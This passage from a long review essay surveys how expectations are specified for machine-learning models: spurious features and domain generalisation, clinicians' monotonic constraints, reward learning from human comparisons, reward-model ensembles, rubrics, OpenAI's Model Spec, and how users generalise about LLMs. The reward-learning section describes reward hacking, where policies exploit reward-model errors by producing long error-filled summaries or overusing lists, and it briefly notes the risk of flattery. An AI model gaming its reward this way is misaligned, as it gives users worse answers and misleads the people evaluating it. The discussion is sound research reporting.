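where Aᵢ is 1 if the expert has ruled out input i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivatives make up the model's input gradient, which Teney and colleagues also used to make several models rely on different features. Ross and colleagues also have a version for cases without an expert, which produces several different classifiers for a person to choose from. They report that their models generalised much better when conditions differed between training and test.

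*Group DRO* (short for group distributionally robust optimisation) is the method behind the second bird network of Sagawa and colleagues. Someone divides the examples into groups, and training minimises the average loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | g ].

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, asks for less knowledge of the task. The developer supplies data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, and training looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one classifier w is the best possible in all of them:

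minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), such that w minimises Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′ in every environment e.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The expectation is that a pattern that holds equally well throughout the training data will also hold elsewhere. Checking the condition exactly is impractical, so the usual version adds a penalty whenever making the model slightly more or less confident would reduce its loss in any environment.

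### One spurious feature

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a model must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They gave a quarter of the digits the wrong label, so a model that identified every shape correctly would be right 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in environment B, but only 10% in the test environment.

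| Rule | Environment A | Environment B | Training average | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With plain training, a model that uses both kinds of evidence still predicts according to colour whenever the two disagree, because colour is more reliable in both training environments.

Group DRO also selects the colour rule if the groups are the two environments, because that rule's worst accuracy is 80% and the shape rule's is 75%. If someone instead groups the digits by label and colour, as Sagawa and colleagues grouped birds by kind and background, the colour rule gets every digit in the mismatched groups wrong. The shape rule gets about 75% of each group right, so group DRO selects it. The objective is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how a person chose the groups.

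IRM rejects the colour rule without anyone specifying that colour should be ignored. A model that uses colour should be 90% confident in environment A and 80% confident in environment B, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A model that uses shape should be 75% confident in both. An expert reaches the same result more directly by ruling out colour, as in the method of Ross and colleagues.

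Choosing shape lowers held-out accuracy from 85% to 75%. This drop doesn't contradict the conjecture, because colour did help on the training data. Suppose instead that shape and colour both match the label perfectly in A and B. Choosing shape then leaves accuracy unchanged, but IRM doesn't favour it, since colour is equally reliable in both environments. Group DRO can't help either, because the mismatched groups are empty. Both methods need some training examples in which colour doesn't match the label, but the expert's ban works without them.

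More varied data can sometimes substitute for a new objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found that existing methods did badly on the Colored MNIST environment where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. When the researchers added another environment in which colour mostly indicated the wrong label, the methods' worst results came much closer to their typical ones.

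### What clinicians expect of a survival model

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested monotonic constraints on the records of 85,432 Americans who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. The task was to predict from 23 features whether each patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and about 75% were. The team used XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Without the constraints, even after training on 68,345 patients, the model's predicted survival rose and fell erratically as the original tumour's stage increased, whereas clinicians expect it only to fall.

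To find out what else clinicians expected, the team surveyed five of them. For each feature, the survey asked how an increase would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The team kept the features on which most of the five agreed that the effect always went in one direction, then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine constraints. Predicted survival could not rise with:

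- age or the burden of other illnesses
- any of four measures of the cancer's stage
- the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood
- either of two grades that pathologists give to the cancer cells

The team then varied the amount of training data to change how underspecified the problem was, reasoning that more models fit the data when there are fewer patients. They used 18 training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. At each size they drew 300 training sets, trained one model with the constraints and one without on each set, and tested both on 17,087 other patients.

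With 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models predicted better. From 300 patients upwards, the two kinds of model performed about equally well. In the example trained on all 68,345 patients, both had a 0.77 probability of ranking a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. The models still differed in their individual predictions, their rankings of patients and the weight they gave to each feature. These differences were largest with the smallest training sets and shrank as the sets grew, then levelled off without disappearing.

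This is much better evidence than the single kidney model for the conjecture that constraints need not reduce performance. It would be worthless if the problem were so loosely specified that almost any constraint left performance intact, because the clinicians' knowledge would then have contributed nothing. Vallon and colleagues tested this by reversing all nine constraints, requiring predicted survival never to fall with age, stage and the other constrained variables. Performance dropped significantly at every training size.

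The reversed constraints failed because they contradicted the records, but a sensible constraint can also contradict them. A hospital deciding whom to treat urgently would want a rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, even though this rule would reduce held-out accuracy.

Training-set size is an imperfect measure of underspecification, because small samples also make any model more erratic. Vallon and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the larger differences seen with small training sets. Their test patients came from the same database and the same two years as the training patients, so the study shows that the constraints did not reduce performance, but not that the constrained models would do better at a new hospital or with today's treatments.

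### Whether clinicians could tell the difference

The team also wanted to know whether clinicians could recognise the model that met their expectations. If so, developers might one day train such models on clinicians' preferences, without a list of constraints. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients. For each patient, they saw one bar chart from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five features that most affected the prediction and how far each had raised or lowered it. The clinicians chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

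They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. They were about equally confident whichever model they chose. This happened even though the team had deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot.

Vallon and colleagues emphasise a more encouraging result, that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations were further apart. Each additional unit of distance raised the odds of that choice by about 34% (p = 0.031), which the team takes as first evidence that clinicians can detect the difference. But clinicians chose the constrained model slightly less than half the time overall, so they probably leaned towards the unconstrained model when the explanations were closer together. Also, only one clinician judged the explanations for each patient.

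All the models in this experiment were trained on 400 patients, so the experiment can't show how clinicians' judgements change with the degree of underspecification. The charts may partly explain the poor result. A model violates a monotonic constraint when its prediction moves the wrong way between two patients who differ in one feature, and a chart for a single patient doesn't show that comparison. The clinicians in the survey could state their expectations when asked directly, but recognising those expectations in a model's output was much harder.

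### Plain training, carefully tuned

The nine constraints concerned one disease, but many researchers have hoped for a training objective that makes models work in new conditions whatever the task. Researchers in this field, called *domain generalisation*, train models on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test them on another, such as sketches.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is a fair comparison of these methods. Both researchers had helped to invent IRM, so they were unlikely to be biased against it. Their testbed, DomainBed, covered seven image datasets and nine methods, including IRM, group DRO and plain training, which pools the data from all the domains and minimises the average error. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method, such as the strength of its penalty, and repeated the whole study three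 times, training 45,900 networks in total.

No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. Plain training also beat the best previously published results on four standard datasets. On PACS, which includes photographs and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Much of the field's apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a poorly tuned baseline.

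The table gives average accuracy in the unseen test domain. In the "training" columns, the researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. In the "test" columns, they used labelled examples from the test domain, which a developer facing a truly new domain wouldn't have.

| Method | All seven datasets, training | All seven datasets, test | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test |
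|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

IRM works on Colored MNIST, the problem it was designed for, but only when the developer chooses its settings using results from the test environment. The worked example suggests why. The colour rule scores 85% on the training environments and the shape rule 75%, so a developer who picks settings by accuracy on those environments will pick ones that leave the colour rule in place, even though the training objective was meant to rule it out.

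Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, because that choice also depends on assumptions about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They add that nobody can test those assumptions in advance.

The baseline that did so well included several explicit expectations. On the five datasets of ordinary images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures, altered their colours and turned some of them grey. They describe such alterations as a way of removing features. Turning a picture grey while keeping its label expresses the expectation that colour should not decide the answer. The comparison doesn't show how the baseline would have done without these expectations.

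*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) similarly found that, on medical data, the specialised methods significantly outperformed plain training only when the researchers had added an extremely strong spurious correlation. Even then, the methods did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report little or no benefit from IRM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports poor results for it on real datasets. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM scores 81.1% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for plain training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares objectives while keeping most of the network fixed, and finds IRM within half a point of plain training on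 three datasets.

Some newer methods do better. The best in the PACS comparison reached 87.3%, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports gains of about two to four points for its own method. However, independent comparisons are stronger evidence, because researchers who propose a method have an interest in its success.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial, reported in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and describe the gains over plain training as marginal. Some of their figures show larger gains. The best method for recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound scored 64.9%, against 59.8% for plain training, and the best for diagnosing faults in motors scored 78.2%, against 69.9%. At judging sentiment, the gain was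 only one point. The method that did best on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, slightly below plain training, so a developer with a new task would have had trouble knowing which method to use.

Results on one test of reliance on spurious features may also fail to carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods by their accuracy on the group where each did worst. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do worse on another benchmark, NICO++. Group DRO's success on Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that it will help elsewhere.

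The biggest gains have come with large pretrained models. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, started from a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. With no further training, it averaged 71.5% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets. Plain fine-tuning reduced this to 65.5%, and CORAL, which makes features statistically similar across domains, to 65.0%. CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original, reached 78.1%.

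CLIPood rests on the explicit expectation that fine-tuning shouldn't destroy what the model already knows, but this expectation concerns training in general, not birds or sketches in particular. Its accuracy was 84.7% on images that the original model had already matched well with their labels and 57.1% on the rest. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize. They used each method's recommended settings, so better tuning might have narrowed CLIPood's lead. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage reporting that ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned form of plain training that Teterwak and others developed in separate work, beat all the recent methods of its time on DomainBed.

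These results count against a broad reading of Hullman and colleagues' thesis. Researchers in domain generalisation turned an important expectation, that models should work in new conditions, into dozens of training objectives. For years these objectives improved little on careful tuning, and most of the later improvement came from more pretraining data. The constraints that worked in these trials were more specific. Clinicians said that survival falls with cancer stage, and Sagawa and colleagues named the combinations of bird and background that mattered. With a general objective like IRM, the model has to learn from the data which features to ignore, and the data are often insufficient for that.

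Zhu and colleagues offer a further reason why plain training is hard to beat. In most of the standard image datasets, one classifier suits every domain, because a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so pooling the data is a sensible way to find that classifier. They prove that pooling falls short when the correct label depends on the domain, as it can when people judge whether a sentence is offensive.

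Suppose a joke offends 90% of readers in one group and 20% in another group of the same size. Overall, 55% of readers find it offensive, so a classifier without information about the reader's group does best by always answering "offensive", and it is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier given the reader's group is wrong 15% of the time. Searching for a rule that holds in every domain can't close this gap, because the two groups expect different answers.

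## Trials of human judgements and written rules as the objective

Nobody has a formula for whether a joke is offensive or what makes a summary good. Most people can still say which of two summaries they prefer and write down some of what they look for. Chatbot developers use both, training models on people's judgements and publishing documents that describe how a model should behave.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

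An early large-scale success in training from preferences involved video games and simulated robots. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, so somebody has to define the reward first. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this is hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. A simple hand-written reward often leads to behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what people wanted. But a person can recognise a backflip on video without being able to program or perform one.

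Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The program acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. Further training fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

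The reward model r gives each output a number. The predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

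About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. On the standard tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds on average to compare each pair. This success is awkward for the thesis of Hullman and colleagues, because a computer could optimise for an expectation that nobody had stated. The reward model formalises what the contractors wanted, but in a form that people can't read.

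### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Rewards of 102 and 101 fit a comparison exactly as well as 2 and 1. This is harmless when a chatbot answers a single question, because the same answer still has the highest reward.

Comparisons between equally long clips of a video game could not rule out a reward that adds 100 points for every moment of play, because the extra points would raise both clips' totals by the same amount. A program trained on that reward, however, could earn more by prolonging the game. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero, because the comparisons left the overall level undetermined.

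Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when such ambiguity is harmless. Let R* be the reward function that captures what people want and R′ the one that the method learned. Write f(R) for the data that R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the developer wants to compute from R, such as the best behaviour. The ambiguity is harmless if

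f(R′) = f(R*) always implies g(R′) = g(R*).

Even a complete ranking of outcomes may not determine which action is best. Suppose people prefer receiving a parcel today to receiving it tomorrow, and prefer tomorrow to never. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A delivery robot has to choose between a safe road that always takes until tomorrow and a risky road that delivers today half the time and otherwise loses the parcel. The risky road is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, while the safe road is worth 9 under the first and 1 under the second. The robot should therefore take the safe road under the first set and the risky road under the second, and asking more people to rank the outcomes would not show which set is right.

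People's inconsistency helps because how often they choose the option with the lower reward shows how far apart the two rewards are, provided that the formula correctly describes how people make mistakes. Under the formula, people would choose tomorrow over never 99.99% of the time if the rewards were 9 and 0, but only 73% of the time if they were 1 and 0. Christiano and colleagues found it useful to adjust the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes slip even when one clip is plainly better.

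Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data. Developers have a finite set of comparisons, which leaves a more common and more dangerous ambiguity. Suppose that in every pair they collected, the more accurate summary was also the longer one. A reward model that measures accuracy and one that measures length would rank every pair the same way, but only the second would give a high score to a long summary full of mistakes.

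This disagreement matters once training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly. If the reward model measures length, long summaries full of mistakes become common even if the comparisons contained nothing like them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The summaries being scored shift in a direction that depends on the reward model's errors, much as the most damaging shift for a random-feature network depended on its weights.

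### Reward models that differ only by seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, measured this ambiguity in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by retraining reward models. The experiment resembles the ones on BERT. They pretrained a network five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. One task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts. A language model wrote 64 summaries for each post, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

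| Size of reward model (parameters) | Held-out accuracy (standard deviation) | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 30% | 59% |
| 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 26% | 55% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 26% | 43% |

Random picks would agree less than 2% of the time, so the reward models had learned a good deal in common. But two of the largest, which had different pretraining seeds and nearly equal accuracy, still chose different summaries about three-quarters of the time. Larger reward models were more accurate but no more likely to agree with each other.

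The scores suggest that some of these disagreements were between summaries of different quality, though many could be between summaries that are about equally good. A summary picked by one of the largest reward models beat the average summary by 2.21 points on that model's own scale. When reward models with other pretraining seeds scored it, the improvement was 1.68 points, so about a quarter of the apparent gain depended on which reward model did the scoring.

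Choosing among 64 finished summaries is a mild form of optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, where the usual objective is to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term measures how far the language model π has moved from its starting point π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. A smaller λ lets the model move further from π₀ to increase its reward. The table shows how a separate, larger reward model scored the resulting summaries.

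| Penalty λ | Trained with a 220-million-parameter reward model | Trained with a 3-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.73 |

With the small reward model, more freedom helped at first but then did a lot of harm. The large one held up much better, which suggests that scale helps. But the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their mistakes. The team found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that hadn't seen those comparisons.

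An obvious remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. But rewards of 102 and 101 fit a comparison as well as rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, so each model can set its own arbitrary level, and the median or minimum of their scores would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))², which favours 0.5 and −0.5 over 102 and 101.

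Averaging the scores of five reward models worked better than using one. Each method picked one of 64 summaries and was scored on how often its pick beat a summary from the original model. A single large reward model won 85.3% of the time. The average of five that shared a pretraining run won 87.3%, and the average of five with separate pretraining runs won 90.0%.

Combining the reward models did not help with mistakes that all of them made. In the data for a helpful chatbot, about 8% of answers contained lists, and people preferred those answers no more often than they rejected them. After training with the combined reward, about half of the answers contained lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries from models trained to be factual became shorter and lost many of their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way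 once outputs are far from the training data. Comparing reward models trained from different seeds can't expose a fault they all share, so someone has to look at the outputs and notice, for example, that they contain more lists than expected.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make this remedy cheaper. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that attach several small sets of trainable weights to one shared network, and others that average the parameters of separately trained reward models. It also warns that strengthening a single reward model can leave its systematic biases in place. Sharing one pretrained network saves money but loses the variety that made the 90.0% result possible.

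### Written criteria as a reward

Comparisons record what people chose but not why. A *rubric*, or marking guide, states the reasons. A developer lists criteria, gives each one a number of points, and has a language model check which of them an answer meets. The reward is then

R = Σ wₖcₖ,

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and cₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

For the travel adviser whose developer forgot to mention visas, a rubric might give three points for correct visa rules, two for staying within the budget and one for a friendly tone. A curt answer that gets the visa rules right and stays within the budget scores 5, while a friendly one that gets the visa rules wrong scores at most 3. Anyone can read these point values and argue that tone deserves more, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model.

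The rubric still leaves gaps. An answer that books the traveller into a hotel that closed last year can earn all six points. Adding a criterion about hotels fixes only that case. Summing the points also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and people may not accept that trade when a mistake means missing a flight. And a grader has to decide what counts as "friendly".

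Some developers write much longer guides. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec contains some hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, and many defaults, which they can. The Spec also contains "decision rubrics" for grey areas. Under the one on side effects, a model should prefer reversible actions and avoid bad surprises, and balance these aims against finishing the task quickly, but the rubric assigns no points to them. These rubrics help a model or a person interpret the document and are not themselves a formula for reward.

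### Gaps in a published specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases that such documents fail to settle. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

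Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. It used a scale of possible answers written for that request, because asking a model directly for a number often gives inconsistent results. In over 70,000 cases the models diverged substantially.

The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document, the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three language models judged compliance by majority vote. All five models broke its rules in 0.7% of cases where they had answered similarly, and in 9.7% of cases where they had disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that when very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault.

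The thirteenfold increase is weaker evidence for that inference than it looks. In a random sample of the requests, at least one model fell short 23.9% of the time and all five did 1.1% of the time. In a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. Among requests where at least one model fell short, then, all five did about 5% of the time in the random sample and 6% in the other. Disagreement is a good way to find hard requests, but these rates give little help in telling whether the document is faulty or the question is difficult. The requests were also designed to cause conflict, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

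The individual cases are more convincing. In some, two rules conflict. The document required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help, and for some research questions any answer seemed to break one rule or the other. In other cases, a rule uses a vague term. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that neither took an "objective point of view", but it's not obvious what answer would have.

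Sometimes the document gave no guidance on which answer was better. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Most people would find those answers more useful, but all five complied with the document. The written criteria therefore don't distinguish between these answers, just as a held-out test doesn't distinguish between models that perform equally well on it.

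The judges also disagreed with one another, even though each had the whole document. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted a curriculum that left them out because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the omission itself was inaccurate. Of the 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% and o3 with 35.5%. A developer who used such verdicts as a reward would train a different model depending on the judge, so part of the ambiguity would move from the answers to the grading.

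All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read such documents more consistently. But if rules truly contradict each other, a newer model would still have to set one of them aside.

### Why OpenAI retired its style rules

Given these gaps, a company could add more rules or rely more on the model's judgement. In March 2026, OpenAI made a strong case for rules. A public rule lets people tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or a choice, and gives them something specific to object to. Evaluators can test whether the model follows it, and the company can't change the rule without changing the published text. If the only instruction were to be "helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse and the public would have nothing to debate.

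OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models would still need rules, because better reasoning can solve a mathematical problem but cannot determine which trade-off between values people ought to accept. It adds that its staff often reached real agreement once they had written a trade-off down precisely. This is the company's account of its own process, but it directly supports stating expectations.

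The same article says that some rules existed only because earlier models were weak. One rule required models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do through reinforcement learning. The article also says that not everything that matters will reduce to explicit rules, and it compares the document to a constitution that can't anticipate every case.

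OpenAI acted on that view in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's stated reason is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version with default guidance on formatting, such as when to use neat bullet points, and on being warm and empathetic. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer.

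Style is a sensible place to start replacing fixed rules with judgement. Some users want bullet points and others hate them, so any fixed rule disappoints somebody, and a conversation often contains enough evidence to tell what the user prefers. A wrong guess does little damage, and the user can correct it at once. Hard rules remain for requests to help make a weapon, because none of this is true of them.

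Adapting to people can go wrong, and the company kept a stronger rule here. A user may ask a model to argue for one side, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not adopt a view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Training on preferences could easily reward such flattery, since people may like answers that agree with them, so the written rule supplies an expectation that human judgements might miss.

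Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The update therefore shifted the balance between rules and judgement but kept both. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions closely, considers them similar in philosophy. Both still consist of principles for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on character.

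Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that some of what OpenAI retired was not a matter of style. The old document had whole sections telling models to "love humanity" and "be curious", and Mowshowitz would have given these more authority. The five values also often conflict, and Mowshowitz finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do when the choice is hard. If that is right, the new document gives the least guidance in the cases that judgement is supposed to handle.

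The new text does recognise two dangers. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants takes the decision away from them. For example, if a model predicts that a user might regret an angry email, it may say so before sending it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

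This matters more if different models use their judgement differently, and Zhang and colleagues found that they often did. When written guidance was ambiguous, the models tended to have different priorities: ethical responsibility for Claude, emotional depth for Google's Gemini, and efficiency for the models from OpenAI and xAI. Each priority is defensible, but a user who hasn't chosen between them gets whichever one training produced. If the choice had been written down as a detailed rule, the user could at least have read it and objected.

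A direct trial would be to train two copies of a model, one on the older rules and the other on the five values, and have people judge how each handles situations that neither document mentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new document and has promised to report later on the training methods it is exploring. Until then, the argument for judgement depends mainly on cases where rules have failed.

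## Studies of what users expect and what they leave unsaid

A model that relies on judgement has to use what people write to infer what they want, and people have to work out what the model can do before they give it a task. Researchers have studied both kinds of guess by surveying people about what they expect of models, searching real conversations for unmet wishes, and deleting parts of instructions to see what AI agents do without them.

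### Judging a model by a few answers

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question before relying on it, so people try a few and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the *human generalisation function*. They measured it in an online survey that used questions from 79 standard test tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements.

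For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a learnable pattern. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, a fine-tuned BERT model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time.

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. An ordinary benchmark score is

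Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x)),

where p(x) is the fixed share of the test that question x makes up, and t is 1 if model f answers it correctly and 0 if not. When people choose the questions, the score becomes

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of questions of type x that people give to this particular model. A better model can now score worse, because its answers also change what people ask it to do. Vafa and colleagues' example has two models that can both do arithmetic. The table adds the assumption that the three subjects supply equal numbers of questions.

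| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| Score on a fixed test | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic | All three |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

Model B can do everything Model A can, and more. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will naturally assume it can also handle the easier kind of calculus. Model B still gives its user twice as many right answers, so whether it is worse in practice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts c points, Model A scores 1 for each question in a subject and Model B scores 2 − c. Model B is therefore worse only if c is greater than 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

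Vafa and colleagues report a similar pattern in eight real models. They scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's actual answers, giving wrong answers more weight for cautious users. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% confident in it, but the worst (0.379) for users who require 99% confidence. However, the eight scores at 99% ranged from 0.379 to 0.392, and the team estimated them from only 500 pairs of questions. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions, not those of people deciding whether to use a model.

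After seeing Llama-2 correctly work out a quantity in economics, for example, people became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers some support for the assumption that people decide whether to use an AI system based on their beliefs about it. It reports that people's beliefs about a system's accuracy strongly predicted whether they handed it a task, while confidence in their own ability added little to the prediction.

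### Exams written for people

Generalising from a few answers works well with people, which is why schools can test a whole subject with a short exam. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is reasonable because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

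They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in F. A model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. Their proof requires a slightly weaker condition, since a test would also work if models had their own misunderstandings but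 its questions happened to detect them. However, someone writing a test only for students has no reason to include such questions.

Researchers tested whether language models that can define a concept can also apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misjudged about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

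Mancoridis and colleagues support their claim that people who understood these concepts would do better with examples, but they offer no control group. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results varied greatly between them. When models judged examples they had written themselves, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact rate, because it applies to any test designed with only human errors in mind.

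### What users ask for after the first answer

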